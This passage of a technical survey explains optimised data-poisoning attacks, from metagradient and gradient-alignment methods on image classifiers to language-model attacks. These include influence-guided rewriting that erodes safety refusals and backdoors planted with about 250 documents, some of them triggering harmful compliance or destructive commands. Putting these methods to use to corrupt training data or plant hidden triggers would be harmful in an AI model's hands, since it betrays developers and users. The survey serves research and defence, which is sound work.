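These are partial sums of the Neumann series that Koh and Liang used to approximate the inverse Hessian. If the learner stops after 100 steps, 7.9 is the correct derivative for the flat loss, and the implicit gradient overstates it.

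With a single step, giving an example z a small extra weight changes A at the rate

−η ∇A(θ₁)ᵀ ∇_θ L(z, θ₀)

This is the influence formula with the inverse Hessian replaced by the constant η, which leaves an inner product of two gradients. To get the slope for a label, the attacker replaces the second gradient with its derivative with respect to the label and divides by n. In the ridge regression, the one-step slopes for the three labels are half the implicit ones, so their ranking is the same. With several parameters the ranking can change, because a single step gives steep and flat directions the same weight. In the table, the two one-step derivatives are equal, although one of the true derivatives is 100 times the other.

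### Running training backwards

*Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) avoids storing the training run by reversing it. The method starts from the final parameters and undoes one update at a time, accumulating derivatives along the way. It also shortens the attacker's copy of the training run to between 60 and 200 steps.

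Gradient descent is hard to reverse exactly. To undo a step, the attacker needs the gradient at the earlier point, which is the point they are trying to find. The algorithm of Muñoz-González and colleagues uses the gradient at the later point instead. In the ridge regression, each forward step halves the distance to the minimum, but each reversed step multiplies it by 1.5 instead of 2. After ten steps forward and ten back, the parameters are only 6% as far from the minimum as they were at the start. Smaller steps reduce this error. It is harmless in ridge regression, where the Hessian is the same everywhere, but in a neural network the algorithm would evaluate derivatives at the wrong points.

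Training with momentum can in principle be reversed exactly, because the optimiser stores its last update. But reversal has to undo the decay applied to that stored update at each step, which magnifies rounding errors. Engstrom and colleagues cite such loss of precision as one reason for not reversing training.

The attack worked on small models. With 100 training emails from Spambase, an attacker who controlled 15% of the data raised the error of two linear classifiers to about 30% and the error of a network with ten hidden units to about 25%. On a set of ransomware samples, the small network was as vulnerable as the linear classifiers.

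Muñoz-González and colleagues then attacked a convolutional network with more than 450,000 parameters, trained on 1,000 images of the digits 1, 5 and 6. They added ten copies of training images, gave the copies wrong labels and optimised their pixels. The network's error hardly rose, while the same attack on logistic regression raised the error from 2% to 4.3%. They suggested that deep networks may be more resilient to poisoning, but called the experiment preliminary.

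The poisoned images suggest another explanation. Those optimised against the network looked the same as the originals, and when Muñoz-González and colleagues tried them on logistic regression, they did about as much harm as random label flips, so the optimisation had evidently changed very little. The attacker also controlled less than 1% of the data. The result may therefore reflect the weakness of this attack more than the robustness of deep networks.

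### Two steps, 24 networks

*MetaPoison*, a targeted attack that alters training images but not their labels, differentiates through only two steps of training. Starting from parameters θ₀, the attacker takes two training steps on data that includes the poison, evaluates A at θ₂, and moves the poisoned pixels along the gradient of A.

Poison optimised against one partly trained network tends to work only on that network, so the attacker uses 24 networks at different stages of training and averages their gradients. After each change to the poison, every network trains for one more epoch, or pass through the data, and any network that has finished training restarts from new random parameters. The poison must therefore move networks towards the attacker's goal across different initial parameters and stages of training.

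*MetaPoison* gives two reasons for unrolling so few steps. Rounding errors grow with each extra step, and earlier work had proved that the error from leaving steps out shrinks exponentially as more steps are unrolled. The second reason is weak when the exponential decay is slow. In the flat example above, the error shrinks by only 0.5% per step, so two steps capture just 1% of the full derivative. The attack probably works because the victim sees the poison in every epoch and its small effects add up.

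The attack was the first with correctly labelled poison to succeed on deep networks trained from random parameters. It also worked on Google's Cloud AutoML service, where the attacker does not know the network's design. These results contradict the earlier impression that deep networks resist poisoning.

*MetaPoison* mistakenly lists Mei and Zhu among those who unrolled the entire training run. As Muñoz-González and colleagues correctly describe, Mei and Zhu replaced training with its optimality conditions and never differentiated through the training steps.

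### Aligning gradients

Several of the same researchers soon found a cheaper attack. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, do not unroll any steps. A training step along the gradient g changes A by about −η∇Aᵀg, so the attacker wants the poisoned images to produce a gradient that points the same way as ∇A. With one trained network, whose parameters θ stay fixed, the attacker chooses small pixel changes Δᵢ that minimise

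1 − cos(∇A(θ), Σᵢ ∇_θ L(xᵢ + Δᵢ, yᵢ; θ))

where A is the loss on the target image under the wrong label, the sum runs over the poisoned images, and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.

Only the sum of the poisoned images' gradients has to match the target gradient, ∇A. Suppose ∇A is (1, 0) and two poisoned images have the gradients (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −0.9). Their cosines with ∇A are only 0.45 and 0.49, but their sum, (1, 0.1), has a cosine of 0.995. Jha and colleagues' label-flipping attack also relies on gradients adding in this way.

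The cosine does not depend on the lengths of the gradients, which vary greatly during training. Geiping and colleagues found that also matching the lengths could make the attack stronger for small, thin networks.

They also adapt a classical theorem to explain why the attack can work. If the training gradient stays sufficiently aligned with ∇A and the steps are small enough, every step of ordinary training also lowers A. The attack does not guarantee these conditions, because it aligns only the poisoned images' share of the gradient, and only at one set of parameters, while the victim's network passes through thousands of others.

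To make the poison work on networks with different initial weights, Geiping and colleagues randomly shift, crop and flip the poisoned images during the optimisation, as the victim's training will. They also restart the optimisation several times and keep the best-aligned result. The attack made a ResNet-34 trained from scratch on ImageNet misclassify chosen images. It altered 0.1% of the training images, or roughly 1,200, changing no colour value by more than 8 on the scale from 0 to 255.

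### Results under common conditions

Researchers had tested these attacks on different networks, with different budgets and often on only a few targets. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues reran several of them under the same conditions and found that many published success rates depended on the original set-up.

The feature-matching attack of Shafahi and colleagues succeeded 92% of the time in a reconstruction of its original test. Its success rate fell to 51% when the victim trained with stochastic gradient descent and ordinary random flips and crops. The success rate of convex polytope, a related attack that surrounds the target in feature space with several poisoned images, fell from 88% to 19%. Flipping the target photograph left to right, without changing the training, reduced the feature-matching attack's success rate to 7%.

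For networks trained from scratch, Schwarzschild and colleagues allowed 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, or 1% of the data, and 250 in TinyImageNet. No colour value could change by more than 8. The table gives the success rates:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Feature matching | 1.3% | 4% |
| Convex polytope | 0.7% | 0% |
| Bullseye polytope | 2.3% | 44% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 1.0% | 0% |
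| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 2.7% | 0% |
| Witches' Brew | 26% | 32% |

Even without poisoning, a network with 94% accuracy would give a typical image any particular wrong label about 0.7% of the time, so most of the attacks had little effect on CIFAR-10. Witches' Brew, the only attack in the table that directly optimises the poison's effect on the training gradient of the whole network, succeeded far more often than the others on that dataset. On TinyImageNet, bullseye polytope, which places the target at the centre of the poisoned images' features, scored higher, but each figure comes from 25 trials and the difference is three successes. The comparison does not include MetaPoison.

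### Choosing a bad model first

The attacks of Geiping and colleagues and of *MetaPoison* change the prediction for a chosen image. Lowering a network's accuracy on everything is harder, because the poison has to counteract what the network learns from thousands of clean examples. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, split the task in two. The attacker first finds parameters θ* that perform badly, by corrupting a trained network's parameters directly. The attacker then looks for poisoned examples that make the training gradient zero at θ*, by minimising

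½‖g_clean(θ*) + ε g_poison(θ*)‖²

Here g_clean and g_poison are the average gradients on the clean and poisoned examples, and ε is the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones. This attack, called gradient cancelling, uses Mei and Zhu's zero-gradient condition, but the attacker holds the parameters fixed and solves for the data. The attacker does not need to train a model while optimising the poison.

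Some targets are out of reach unless the attacker adds enough examples. Lu and colleagues derive the minimum for logistic regression. Let t be the score that the target model gives an example, with a positive sign if the model classifies it correctly. The inner product of θ* with that example's gradient is −t/(1 + eᵗ). Poisoned examples must bring the total to zero, but none can contribute less than −0.278, the value at t = 1.28. The attack therefore needs

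ε ≥ ⟨θ*, g_clean(θ*)⟩ / 0.278

Suppose there is one input feature and the target model misclassifies every clean example with a score of −0.5. The inner product is 0.311, and the attacker must add 112 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones. Dividing the target's weight by five leaves every prediction unchanged but raises the scores to −0.1, so the attacker needs only 19 per 100. But to reach a score of 1.28, the poisoned inputs must then be 12.8 times the size of the clean inputs, compared with 2.6 times for the original target.

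Least-squares regression has no such minimum if the inputs and labels are unlimited, because a single example can produce a gradient of any size. For neural networks, meeting the corresponding bound is necessary but may not be sufficient. Even if the gradient at θ* is zero, training may not end there, so Lu and colleagues retrained every network from scratch to measure the damage.

On CIFAR-10, adding 3% poisoned data lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy by 13.7 percentage points, from 95.0%. The best earlier attack lowered it by 5.5 points, and an adapted version of gradient matching by 6.0. The attacker changed only the images, not their labels. Lu and colleagues estimated that reaching the target parameters would have required adding 129% poisoned data, so the attack lowered accuracy without fully reaching them.

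In these tests, the poisoned pixels could take values outside the range of real images. On MNIST with 3% poisoned data added, restricting the pixels to the normal range roughly halved the damage for logistic regression and a fully connected network, and reduced it from 9.6 to 5.9 points for a convolutional network. An attacker who has to supply ordinary image files would face this restriction.

### The whole run, with less memory

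Engstrom and colleagues differentiate through every step of training without storing every state. Their algorithm, REPLAY, recreates the missing states by retraining. This requires the training run to be exactly repeatable, so the attacker fixes the order of the data, the random crops and every other source of randomness.

For a run of 4,096 steps, the attacker trains once and saves 16 evenly spaced states, which divide the run into segments of 256 steps. To work backwards, the attacker reruns the last segment, again saving 16 evenly spaced states, then reruns the last 16 steps and saves the state at each one. After differentiating through those 16 steps, the attacker deletes their saved states and moves on to the previous 16 steps.

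Dividing each segment into k parts requires storing about k logₖ T states and doing 1 + logₖ T times the work of ordinary training, not counting the backward pass. When T = 4,096, choosing k = 16 means storing 48 states instead of 4,096 and doing the work of four training runs. Choosing k = 2 means storing 24 states and doing the work of 13 runs.

The resulting gradient is exact up to rounding but can still be useless. The function f(z) = z + 0.01 sin(1000z) increases over any step in z larger than a few hundredths, but its slope varies between −9 and 11 and is negative at almost half of all points, so an attacker who followed the slope would often move z the wrong way. Engstrom and colleagues found that the loss of a network trained by standard methods can be similarly jagged as a function of its training data.

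### Making training smoother

The metasmoothness score measures the problem by comparing three training runs: one on the original data, one on data with a small random change, and one on data with twice that change. Each parameter counts as +1 if the first and second halves of the change moved it in the same direction, and −1 if they moved it in opposite directions. The score is the average of these values, with more weight given to parameters that moved farther overall.

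Suppose one parameter moves by 0.3 and then by another 0.2, while a second moves by 0.1 and then by −0.2. The sizes of their overall movements are 0.5 and 0.1, so the score is (0.5 − 0.1)/0.6 = 0.67. A score of 1 means that every parameter that moved overall went in the same direction both times.

Engstrom and colleagues tried various changes to a ResNet-9, a small image network, trained on CIFAR-10. Widening the network and scaling down its final output made training smoother. Moving batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, to before each nonlinear function instead of after it also did. These changes reduced accuracy only slightly, and the smoother versions were much easier to attack by following the metagradient.

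The score covers only one random direction at a time, and the researchers chose the changes by trial and error. Still, an attacker can use it as a test before committing computation to an attack.

### Optimising images and labels together

For the poisoning experiment, Engstrom and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into 40,000 training images, 10,000 validation images and 10,000 test images. The attacker may replace 1,000 training examples, or 2.5%, and wants to raise the loss on the validation images. The attack starts from the original examples and repeats four steps:

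1. Train a new network from random parameters on freshly shuffled data that includes the current poison.
2. Use REPLAY to compute the gradient of the loss on a batch of validation images with respect to every poisoned pixel and label.
3. Move each value by a fixed amount in the direction that raises this loss.
4. Return pixels to the range of real images and make each label a valid probability distribution.

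The labels are soft and change along with the images. Each round uses a new network and a new order of examples, so the poison cannot depend on the details of one run.

Poisoning 2.5% of the training data reduced accuracy on the test images from 92.4% to 78%. For comparison, a single-layer network reaches 83% on unaltered CIFAR-10. Because Engstrom and colleagues optimised images and labels together, the result does not show how much the labels contributed to the drop.

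Under the same pixel limits, gradient cancelling reduced accuracy by less than one point. Lu and colleagues had reported a drop of 13.7 points, and Engstrom and colleagues attribute the difference to those limits. On MNIST, however, the limits reduced the damage by only about half, so differences in the network and training procedure may also have contributed.

An attacker usually cannot make the victim train smoothly. Engstrom and colleagues therefore trained a corresponding network with standard settings on data containing the finished poison. Its accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%. About 70% of the damage to the smooth network carried over, so an attacker can optimise the poison on their own smooth network and then use it against an ordinary one. The attacker in this test knew the other 39,000 training examples and the general design of the victim's network, and a less informed attacker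 might do less harm.

The experiment also casts doubt on the idea that deep networks resist indiscriminate poisoning. Earlier attacks of this kind were weak partly because they used poor approximations to the metagradient or, like gradient cancelling, tried to make training produce a model chosen in advance.

### Computing costs

The attacks differ greatly in how much computation they require:

| Attack | Training steps differentiated | Approximate computation |
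|---|---|---|
| Muñoz-González and colleagues | 60 to 200, in reverse | One short run forwards and back for each update to one poisoned example |
| *MetaPoison* | 2, on each of 24 networks | About 8,900 epochs |
| Geiping and colleagues | None | One trained network, plus about the time of one epoch |
| Lu and colleagues | None | 1,000 passes over the poisoned examples, after choosing a target |
| Engstrom and colleagues | All | Several training runs for each update to all poisoned examples |

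Geiping and colleagues estimate that *MetaPoison* needs 8,900 epochs, equivalent to training about 44 victim networks for 200 epochs each. On the small images of CIFAR-10, this is practical, and the attack took about six hours on one graphics processor to produce 500 poisoned images. On ImageNet, the same number of epochs would require more than ten billion passes through the network.

Gradient cancelling takes less computation than 1,000 ordinary training epochs, because the attacker computes the clean gradient once and then makes 1,000 passes over only the poison. With 3% added data, those passes process no more images than 30 ordinary epochs.

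Approximations that need little compute have worked better in targeted attacks than in indiscriminate ones. Geiping and colleagues report that gradient alignment succeeds more often than MetaPoison and uses far less compute. In indiscriminate attacks, which aim to lower overall accuracy, the full metagradient did far more damage than gradient cancelling. This is probably because a targeted attacker needs to change only one prediction, which many different small changes to the network would do, whereas an indiscriminate attacker has to anticipate how training on all the clean data will respond to the poison.

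Even with REPLAY, differentiating through a full run still takes a lot of computing time. Each backward pass through a training step takes two to three times as many operations as an ordinary backward pass, and much of the software that speeds up normal training does not support this kind of pass.

For larger models, Engstrom and colleagues differentiated through only the end of the run. To select useful training data for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, they gave every candidate example an adjustable extra weight at a single step, number 2,800 of 3,125. The earlier steps do not depend on these weights, so the backward pass covers only the last few hundred steps. The derivative with respect to each weight is then used to estimate the effect of adding another copy of that example throughout training.

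Engstrom and colleagues used the same method to choose instruction data for Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters. The model's accuracy on a set of reasoning tasks was 36.7% when it trained on the selected data, compared with 35.2% when it trained on all the data. An attacker could reverse the objective and select the most harmful examples instead. Engstrom and colleagues also suggest optimising text itself so that models cannot learn from it without permission.

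## Optimised changes to language-model training data

A language model's training text supplies its own labels, because the model learns to predict each token, a word or piece of a word, from the ones before it. Its loss on a document is

−Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Each token is a label at its own position and part of the input at every later position. An attacker who replaces the tenth token of a 200-token document therefore changes one label and the inputs used to predict the 190 tokens after it.

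Fine-tuning examples usually pair an instruction with a response, and the loss covers only the response's tokens, so the response serves as the label. For training on human preferences, *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) treats the preference pair as the equivalent of the label.

### From influence scores to edited documents

*Infusion* applies Koh and Liang's formula for altered training inputs to whole networks. The attacker has full access to a model similar to the victim's and a representative sample of its training data, and may edit about 100 training examples. The attacker controls neither the order of the data nor any later training. The attack has four steps:

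1. Choose an objective A, such as the negative log-probability of a wrong class on one test image, and compute s = (G + λI)⁻¹∇A with EK-FAC, the layer-by-layer curvature approximation.
2. Score every training example by its upweighting influence on A, and pick the 100 examples at one end of the ranking.
3. Move each of these examples a short way in the direction that lowers A, bring it back within the permitted distance of the original, and repeat.
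4. Put the edited examples in place of the originals and retrain the model from a late checkpoint.

The slope in the third step is

−(1/n) ∂_z [sᵀ ∇_θ L(z, θ̂)]

where z stands for the contents of the example. The expression in brackets is a single number, so automatic differentiation can find its slope with respect to every pixel or token vector at once.

The second step ranks examples by upweighting influence, which can be small even when an example's slope is steep. *Infusion* compares five ways of choosing examples, including random choice and the opposite end of the ranking. The end of the ranking that it uses worked best, but none of the five methods ranks examples by slope. The paper is also inconsistent about the sign, since the chosen examples already support the target behaviour according to the formula but oppose it according to the explanation.

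### Changing what an image classifier predicts

The main test used a small ResNet, trained for ten epochs on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images. In each trial, the researchers took one test image and one target class, edited the pixels of 100 training images (0.2%) and retrained the last epoch. They ran 2,000 trials, pairing each of 200 test images with each of the ten classes.

The target class became more probable in every trial, by 23 percentage points on average. It was the network's top prediction in 10% of trials before the attack and in 37% afterwards. The initial 10%, or 200 of the 2,000 trials, arises because the ten targets for each image include the class that the network already predicts, which is usually the true one. The attack changed the prediction to the target in 547 (30%) of the other 1,800 trials.

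Random noise of the same size had almost no effect, so the direction of the edits mattered. Replacing the single most influential training image with a copy of the test image, given the target label, had less effect than the optimised edits. Replacing all 100 images this way had a larger effect, although the optimised edits matched it in some trials.

The attack's main weakness is that the network trained on the poison for only one epoch. The effect generally shrank when the researchers restarted from earlier checkpoints, so that the network saw the poison for longer, and it was weaker after a full ten epochs from scratch. This is what one would expect from Bae and colleagues' analysis. The headline figures therefore overstate the attack's effect on a victim who trains from scratch on the edited data.

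Edits optimised for one kind of network sometimes worked on another. In 300 trials with the ResNet and a plain convolutional network, edits made for the convolutional network transferred to the ResNet better than the other way round. Shifts of 20 to 50 points were common, but the plots show only the best change for each pair of classes, so typical transfer was probably weaker.

### A cipher with a confident model

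The researchers next attacked a transformer with 4.8 million parameters that had learned the Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. The prompt states this number, called the shift, and the researchers tried to make the model encrypt with a different shift.

The attack edited 100 of the 30,000 training examples. In one trial with a 29-letter alphabet, the prompt specified a shift of 16 and the attacker wanted the model to use 9. The log-probability margin of the attacker's answer rose by 2.24, more than the margin for any other wrong shift, but the model still assigned a high probability to the right answer.

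The attack generally worked best where the model already assigned the wrong answer a higher probability. With 26 letters, it also worked better on shifts that share a factor with 26. Models often learn this kind of arithmetic by representing letters as points on a circle, and the researchers suggest that the attack exploits regularities in that representation. With 29 letters, no such shifts exist because 29 is prime, and the attack was less successful and its success varied less between shifts.

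The attacker made these edits by adding small vectors to the tokens' embeddings (their numerical representations), not by changing the text, and the model trained on the result. An attacker cannot make such edits by publishing documents.

### Why tokens are hard to optimise

Tokens can only be swapped for other tokens, whereas a pixel's brightness can be adjusted slightly. The gradient describes the effect of moving a token's embedding a short distance, but the nearest other token's embedding may be far away, so the gradient may not accurately predict the effect of a swap.

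Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, A, B and C, with one-dimensional embeddings 0, 1 and 3. The document contains A, and the attacker's objective is (e − 1)², where e is the token's embedding. The objective's slope at A is −2.

| Replacement for A | Change the slope predicts | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| B | −2 | −1 |
| C | −6 | +3 |

The gradient recommends C, which makes matters worse, although B would be perfect.

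The attacker can also relax the choice of token, as with soft labels, by letting a position hold a weighted mixture of tokens. Following the gradient then moves weight from A to C until the mixture is two thirds A and one third C. Its embedding is exactly 1, so the relaxed attack succeeds. But rounding to the heaviest token restores A and leaves the document unchanged. In a real document, the attacker has to round many positions at once, and each replacement affects how the model processes the tokens around it.

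*Infusion* uses this relaxation for its last and hardest test. Each position in a document holds a distribution over 50,257 tokens. After each gradient step, the method restores the weights to a valid distribution and limits their spread. At the end, it keeps the token with the largest weight at each position. The method changed about 19 tokens per document, or 10% of its length.

The researchers attacked an 8-million-parameter model trained on 2.12 million very simple stories. They wanted it to predict one animal where it would normally predict another, such as "cat" instead of "bee". They edited 100 of the 64,000 documents used in the last 1,000 training steps and reran only those steps. In 90 trials with different pairs of animals, the model's preference usually shifted towards the chosen animal, and the chosen animal gained more probability than eight others. But it became more likely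 than the usual animal at only about 0.1% of positions.

In one puzzling edit to a document, meant to make the model predict "cat" in place of "bee", the method deleted "cat" and inserted "bee" and "hive". Perhaps the new words teach the model to connect bees with the rest of a story about a cat, but the experiment does not test this. The researchers blame the weak results on a combination of a larger model, a smaller share of poisoned data, less accurate influence estimates and the rounding of tokens, but they did not measure how much each contributed.

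The effect of optimised text can survive a full pretraining run, however. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) used gradients to write text that taught language models a secret response to a secret prompt, even though neither appeared in the training data. They trained the models from scratch and poisoned less than 0.005% of the tokens. They wanted dataset owners to be able to prove that someone had trained on their data, and their test detected this with p < 10⁻⁵⁵. Such a small p-value shows that the models had learned something about the secret, but it doesn't measure how readily they would produce the response.

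### Rewriting the response

When attacking fine-tuning, it is simpler to choose examples by their influence scores and have a person or another model write new responses than to search for tokens. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested this as a way to steer models. Their main target was abstention, where a model declines to answer a question that has no reliable answer.

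They again used EK-FAC, this time to score 64,000 fine-tuning examples by their influence on the log-probability of abstaining responses to 300 questions, and selected the 1,600 highest-ranked and 1,600 lowest-ranked examples. In separate training runs, they deleted each group, doubled its weight, or kept its instructions and replaced its responses with stock phrases declining to answer. Every run started from the same base model and used the same data order.

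Deleting or reweighting the examples had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the opposite direction to the prediction. Rewriting them made abstention more common in all four models. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained:

| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Highest-ranked rewritten | Lowest-ranked rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
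| OLMo2-1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo2-7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

The cross-entropy gradient probably explains part of why replacing a token has more effect than deleting or reweighting the example. The gradient for each token's score is the model's probability minus the label, which is 1 for the target token and 0 for the others. If the model already gives the original token a probability of 0.95, the gradient for that token's score has a magnitude of only 0.05, so deleting the example or doubling its weight changes little. Replacing the token changes the gradient for both tokens' scores by 1, which is 20 times as much. Upweighting influence differs from label sensitivity in regression for the same reason.

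Luo and colleagues use influence scores, which describe small changes in an example's weight, only to choose which examples to rewrite. They caution that rewriting is not a larger version of the change these scores predict. They also recomputed each example's score with its new response, at the original model's parameters. Apart from a constant factor, the difference between the new and old scores is Koh and Liang's estimate of the effect of replacing one example with another. This difference favoured abstention in every group and was largest for the lowest-ranked examples, which also gave the largest gains in three of the four models. Ranking examples by this difference from the start would be closer to the theory, but Luo and colleagues did not try it.

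Of nine ways of choosing examples tested on OLMo2-1B, influence gave the strongest lasting effect. The other eight included the size of the gradient, the loss, and TRAK, a faster attribution method. Ignoring the sign of the influence score worked about as well, which makes sense if the new response determines the direction of the change. Rewriting 3,200 examples had a larger effect than rewriting 800, but the effects of deleting or upweighting examples did not consistently rise or fall with the number of examples.

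Rankings also partly transferred between models. OLMo2-1B and OLMo2-7B shared 42% of their highest-ranked examples and 50% of their lowest-ranked ones, compared with 2.5% expected by chance. Examples ranked as influential using the smaller model were generally still better targets than random ones in the other three models. An attacker could therefore compute influence on a small model instead of a large one, though with less predictable results.

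Models trained on the rewritten examples improved most on the kinds of question used to compute influence, and their scores on general tests hardly changed, so they were not simply declining everything. However, they did abstain wrongly more often. For OLMo2-7B, the share of abstentions that were justified fell from 77% to 68% after the researchers rewrote the lowest-ranked examples.

The same method can weaken a model's safety training. Luo and colleagues ranked examples in OLMo2-7B's training data by their influence on refusals, then replaced the responses in selected examples with phrases agreeing to comply. When they rewrote the highest-ranked examples, the average safety score on five benchmarks of harmful requests fell from 0.81 to 0.46. When they rewrote random examples, it fell to 0.55, so random selection did about three quarters as much damage. Rewriting the lowest-ranked examples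 lowered the score no more than rewriting random ones.

Rewriting works only for behaviours that a stock response can express, such as refusing or complying. It also openly demonstrates the behaviour in the training data, whereas *Infusion* tries to induce a behaviour without demonstrating it.

### Rewarding a text generator

Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, avoid differentiating with respect to tokens. Their method, Dataset Policy Gradient, uses one language model to write training data for another. It differentiates only with respect to the weight of each text, which is an ordinary number, and uses the result as a reward:

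1. The generator writes a batch of texts.
2. A fresh copy of the target model trains on them, with every text's weight wᵢ equal to 1.
3. The metagradient −dA/dwᵢ shows how much a little more weight on text i would have helped the objective. This is the reward for text i.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the generator more likely to write texts like those with high rewards.

Suppose the generator writes two versions of an article, with rewards of 0.3 and −0.1. Their average is 0.1, so the first version scores 0.2 above it and the second 0.2 below it. The update makes the first version more likely and the second less likely. The generator always produces real text, so its output doesn't need rounding.

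The metagradient gives each text its own reward, which Thrush and colleagues compute with the same approach as Engstrom and colleagues. The simplest alternative is to train the target model, measure A, and give the whole batch one reward. That reward would provide almost no information about which texts helped, since each batch in the largest experiment contained 98,304 texts.

Thrush and colleagues chose strange objectives to see how precisely training data could control a model. The generator paraphrased Wikipedia articles, and GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, trained on the paraphrases for 96 steps. The aim was for this training to move a 21-by-21 patch of GPT-2's weights up or down in the pattern of a QR code. After 200 rounds of training the generator, the pattern was scannable. The researchers had the resources to run this experiment only once.

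A smaller experiment compared variants of the method by drawing the number 67 in a six-by-seven patch of weights. Only the variant that used Adam and differentiated through all 96 steps got every pixel right, and it needed a second run with different articles to do so. The paraphrases still read like ordinary Wikipedia text. Adam was also the only optimiser that made reasonable progress on another objective, lowering the overall size of GPT-2's output weights.

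### Why Adam mattered

Thrush and colleagues' method failed when they used plain stochastic gradient descent inside the metagradient calculation, even after they tried up to 14 learning rates. Data from a generator trained this way still failed when they used Adam to train the target model on it.

With one plain gradient step, the reward is just the inner product of two gradients. Adam rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient. On the first step from a fresh start, a parameter with gradient g moves by −ηg/(|g| + ε), where ε is a small constant. The size of the derivative of this step with respect to g is

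ηε/(|g| + ε)²

With ε = 0.01, the derivative is 0.0098η for a parameter with a gradient of 1 and 25η for one with a gradient of 0.01. Plain gradient descent would give η for both. Adam's metagradient therefore concentrates on parameters whose gradients are near zero, because a small change in the data can reverse their direction. This may be especially useful for drawing a picture out of upward and downward parameter changes, though it does not explain every result.

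Thrush and colleagues prove that their update approximates the ideal one, with an error of order η^(1/4)B^(−1/2) + √(ηT) for T steps with batches of B texts. The proof covers only plain gradient descent, which didn't work in practice, but they conjecture that a similar bound holds for Adam.

Two further experiments used Llama 3.2 as the target and differentiated through a single training step. When the objective was the target's loss on German, Spanish, French or Italian text, the generator learned to paraphrase English articles in that language, although its prompt never mentioned translation. When the objective was the loss on an arbitrary 32-character identifier, the generator learned to write the identifier. In both cases the optimised data openly contained the target behaviour, because that was an effective way to teach it.

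Thrush and colleagues mention data poisoning as a risk but do not test an attack. The generator wrote all the training data in the runs they measured, so no clean data diluted its effect. An attacker who controls a small share of a large dataset has a much harder task.

### Inserting documents without optimisation

Souly and colleagues planted backdoors in language models without computing gradients of the attacker's objective. Each poisoned document consisted of up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, the trigger phrase and 400 to 900 random tokens. At every model size tested, 250 of these documents, about 420,000 tokens in all, were enough to plant the backdoor.

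The measure of the attack's success was the rise in perplexity, which is how unpredictable the model's text was, when the trigger appeared. A rise of 50 already meant visibly degraded text, and the attack produced rises of more than 200 in every model. The largest models learned the backdoor at a similar point in training to the smallest, after a similar number of poisoned documents, although they had seen over 20 times as much clean data.

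Souly and colleagues also resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples they needed, and smaller experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo gave similar results.

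These results are hard to compare with those of the optimised edits to the stories, though the edits look weaker. The edits in *Infusion* changed about 1,900 tokens in total, little more than one of Souly and colleagues' documents contains. They also had to change what the model does in ordinary sentences, where thousands of clean stories train it to do the opposite. A backdoor's trigger is absent from the clean data, so no clean example trains the model against the backdoor. This probably helps to explain why adding more clean data does so little to stop it.

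Souly and colleagues leave open whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. In the Pythia experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned text into the training data. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, limits the finding to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour.

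### Choosing which examples to poison

Even for a simple backdoor, success can depend heavily on which examples are poisoned. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) varied only this choice, keeping the model, the clean data, the trigger and the number of poisoned examples fixed. Across three backdoors in LLaMA-3-8B, the success rate ranged from 3% to 80%.

The backdoors made the model refuse a harmless request, output a destructive command or agree to a harmful request. In small-scale tests with two to five poisoned examples, Muhamed and colleagues compared three methods of selecting sets of examples, using 1,500 training runs for each. The first method tried the sets with the highest total influence scores, calculated with the best influence method they had tested. The second tried random sets. The third trained a small language model to predict a set's success from its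 text, used it to rank new sets and tested the highest-ranked.

| Method | Refusal | Command | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total influence | 58% | 68% | 41% |
| Best random set | 39% | 76% | 52% |
| Learned predictor | 72% | 92% | 67% |

On average, choosing sets by influence score did no better than trying random sets and keeping the best. Raising the scores did not reliably help either. For a smaller model, enlarging the pool of candidates from 900 to 50,000 raised the scores of the top sets, but success fell from 36% to 16%. Editing tokens to raise an example's score increased success from 38% to 69% for the refusal backdoor, but success stayed between 9% and 13% for the other two.

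Adding up individual scores cannot capture how examples work together. For the refusal backdoor, a greedy search that tested every addition by retraining found a set of four examples with 76% success. The four examples that worked best individually reached 49% as a set, and four copies of the single best example reached 0%. The first two examples in the greedy set also reached 0%, and adding the third raised success to 33%.

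The learned predictor avoids the implicit gradient but requires hundreds of training runs, which is practical for fine-tuning on a few hundred examples but not for pretraining. However, a predictor trained on small runs could choose poisoned examples for larger ones. With 900 to 1,000 clean examples and five to nine poisoned ones, the poisoned sets it chose succeeded 58% to 80% of the time, compared with 20% to 34% for the average random set. It also worked through a commercial fine-tuning service that gives no access to the model's internals, where two poisoned examples among 200 clean ones gave 72% success on Kimi-K2.5, a trillion-parameter model.

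Muhamed and colleagues deliberately used about the smallest number of poisoned examples that had any effect, which is where the choice of examples should matter most. With so few, the amount of clean data can matter too. When they doubled the clean data and kept the same poison, the attack's success rate fell to 0% under full-batch training, in which every step uses all the data. With ordinary small-batch training on the same data, it still reached as high as 71% for some random seeds.

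## Detecting poisoned data and bounding the damage

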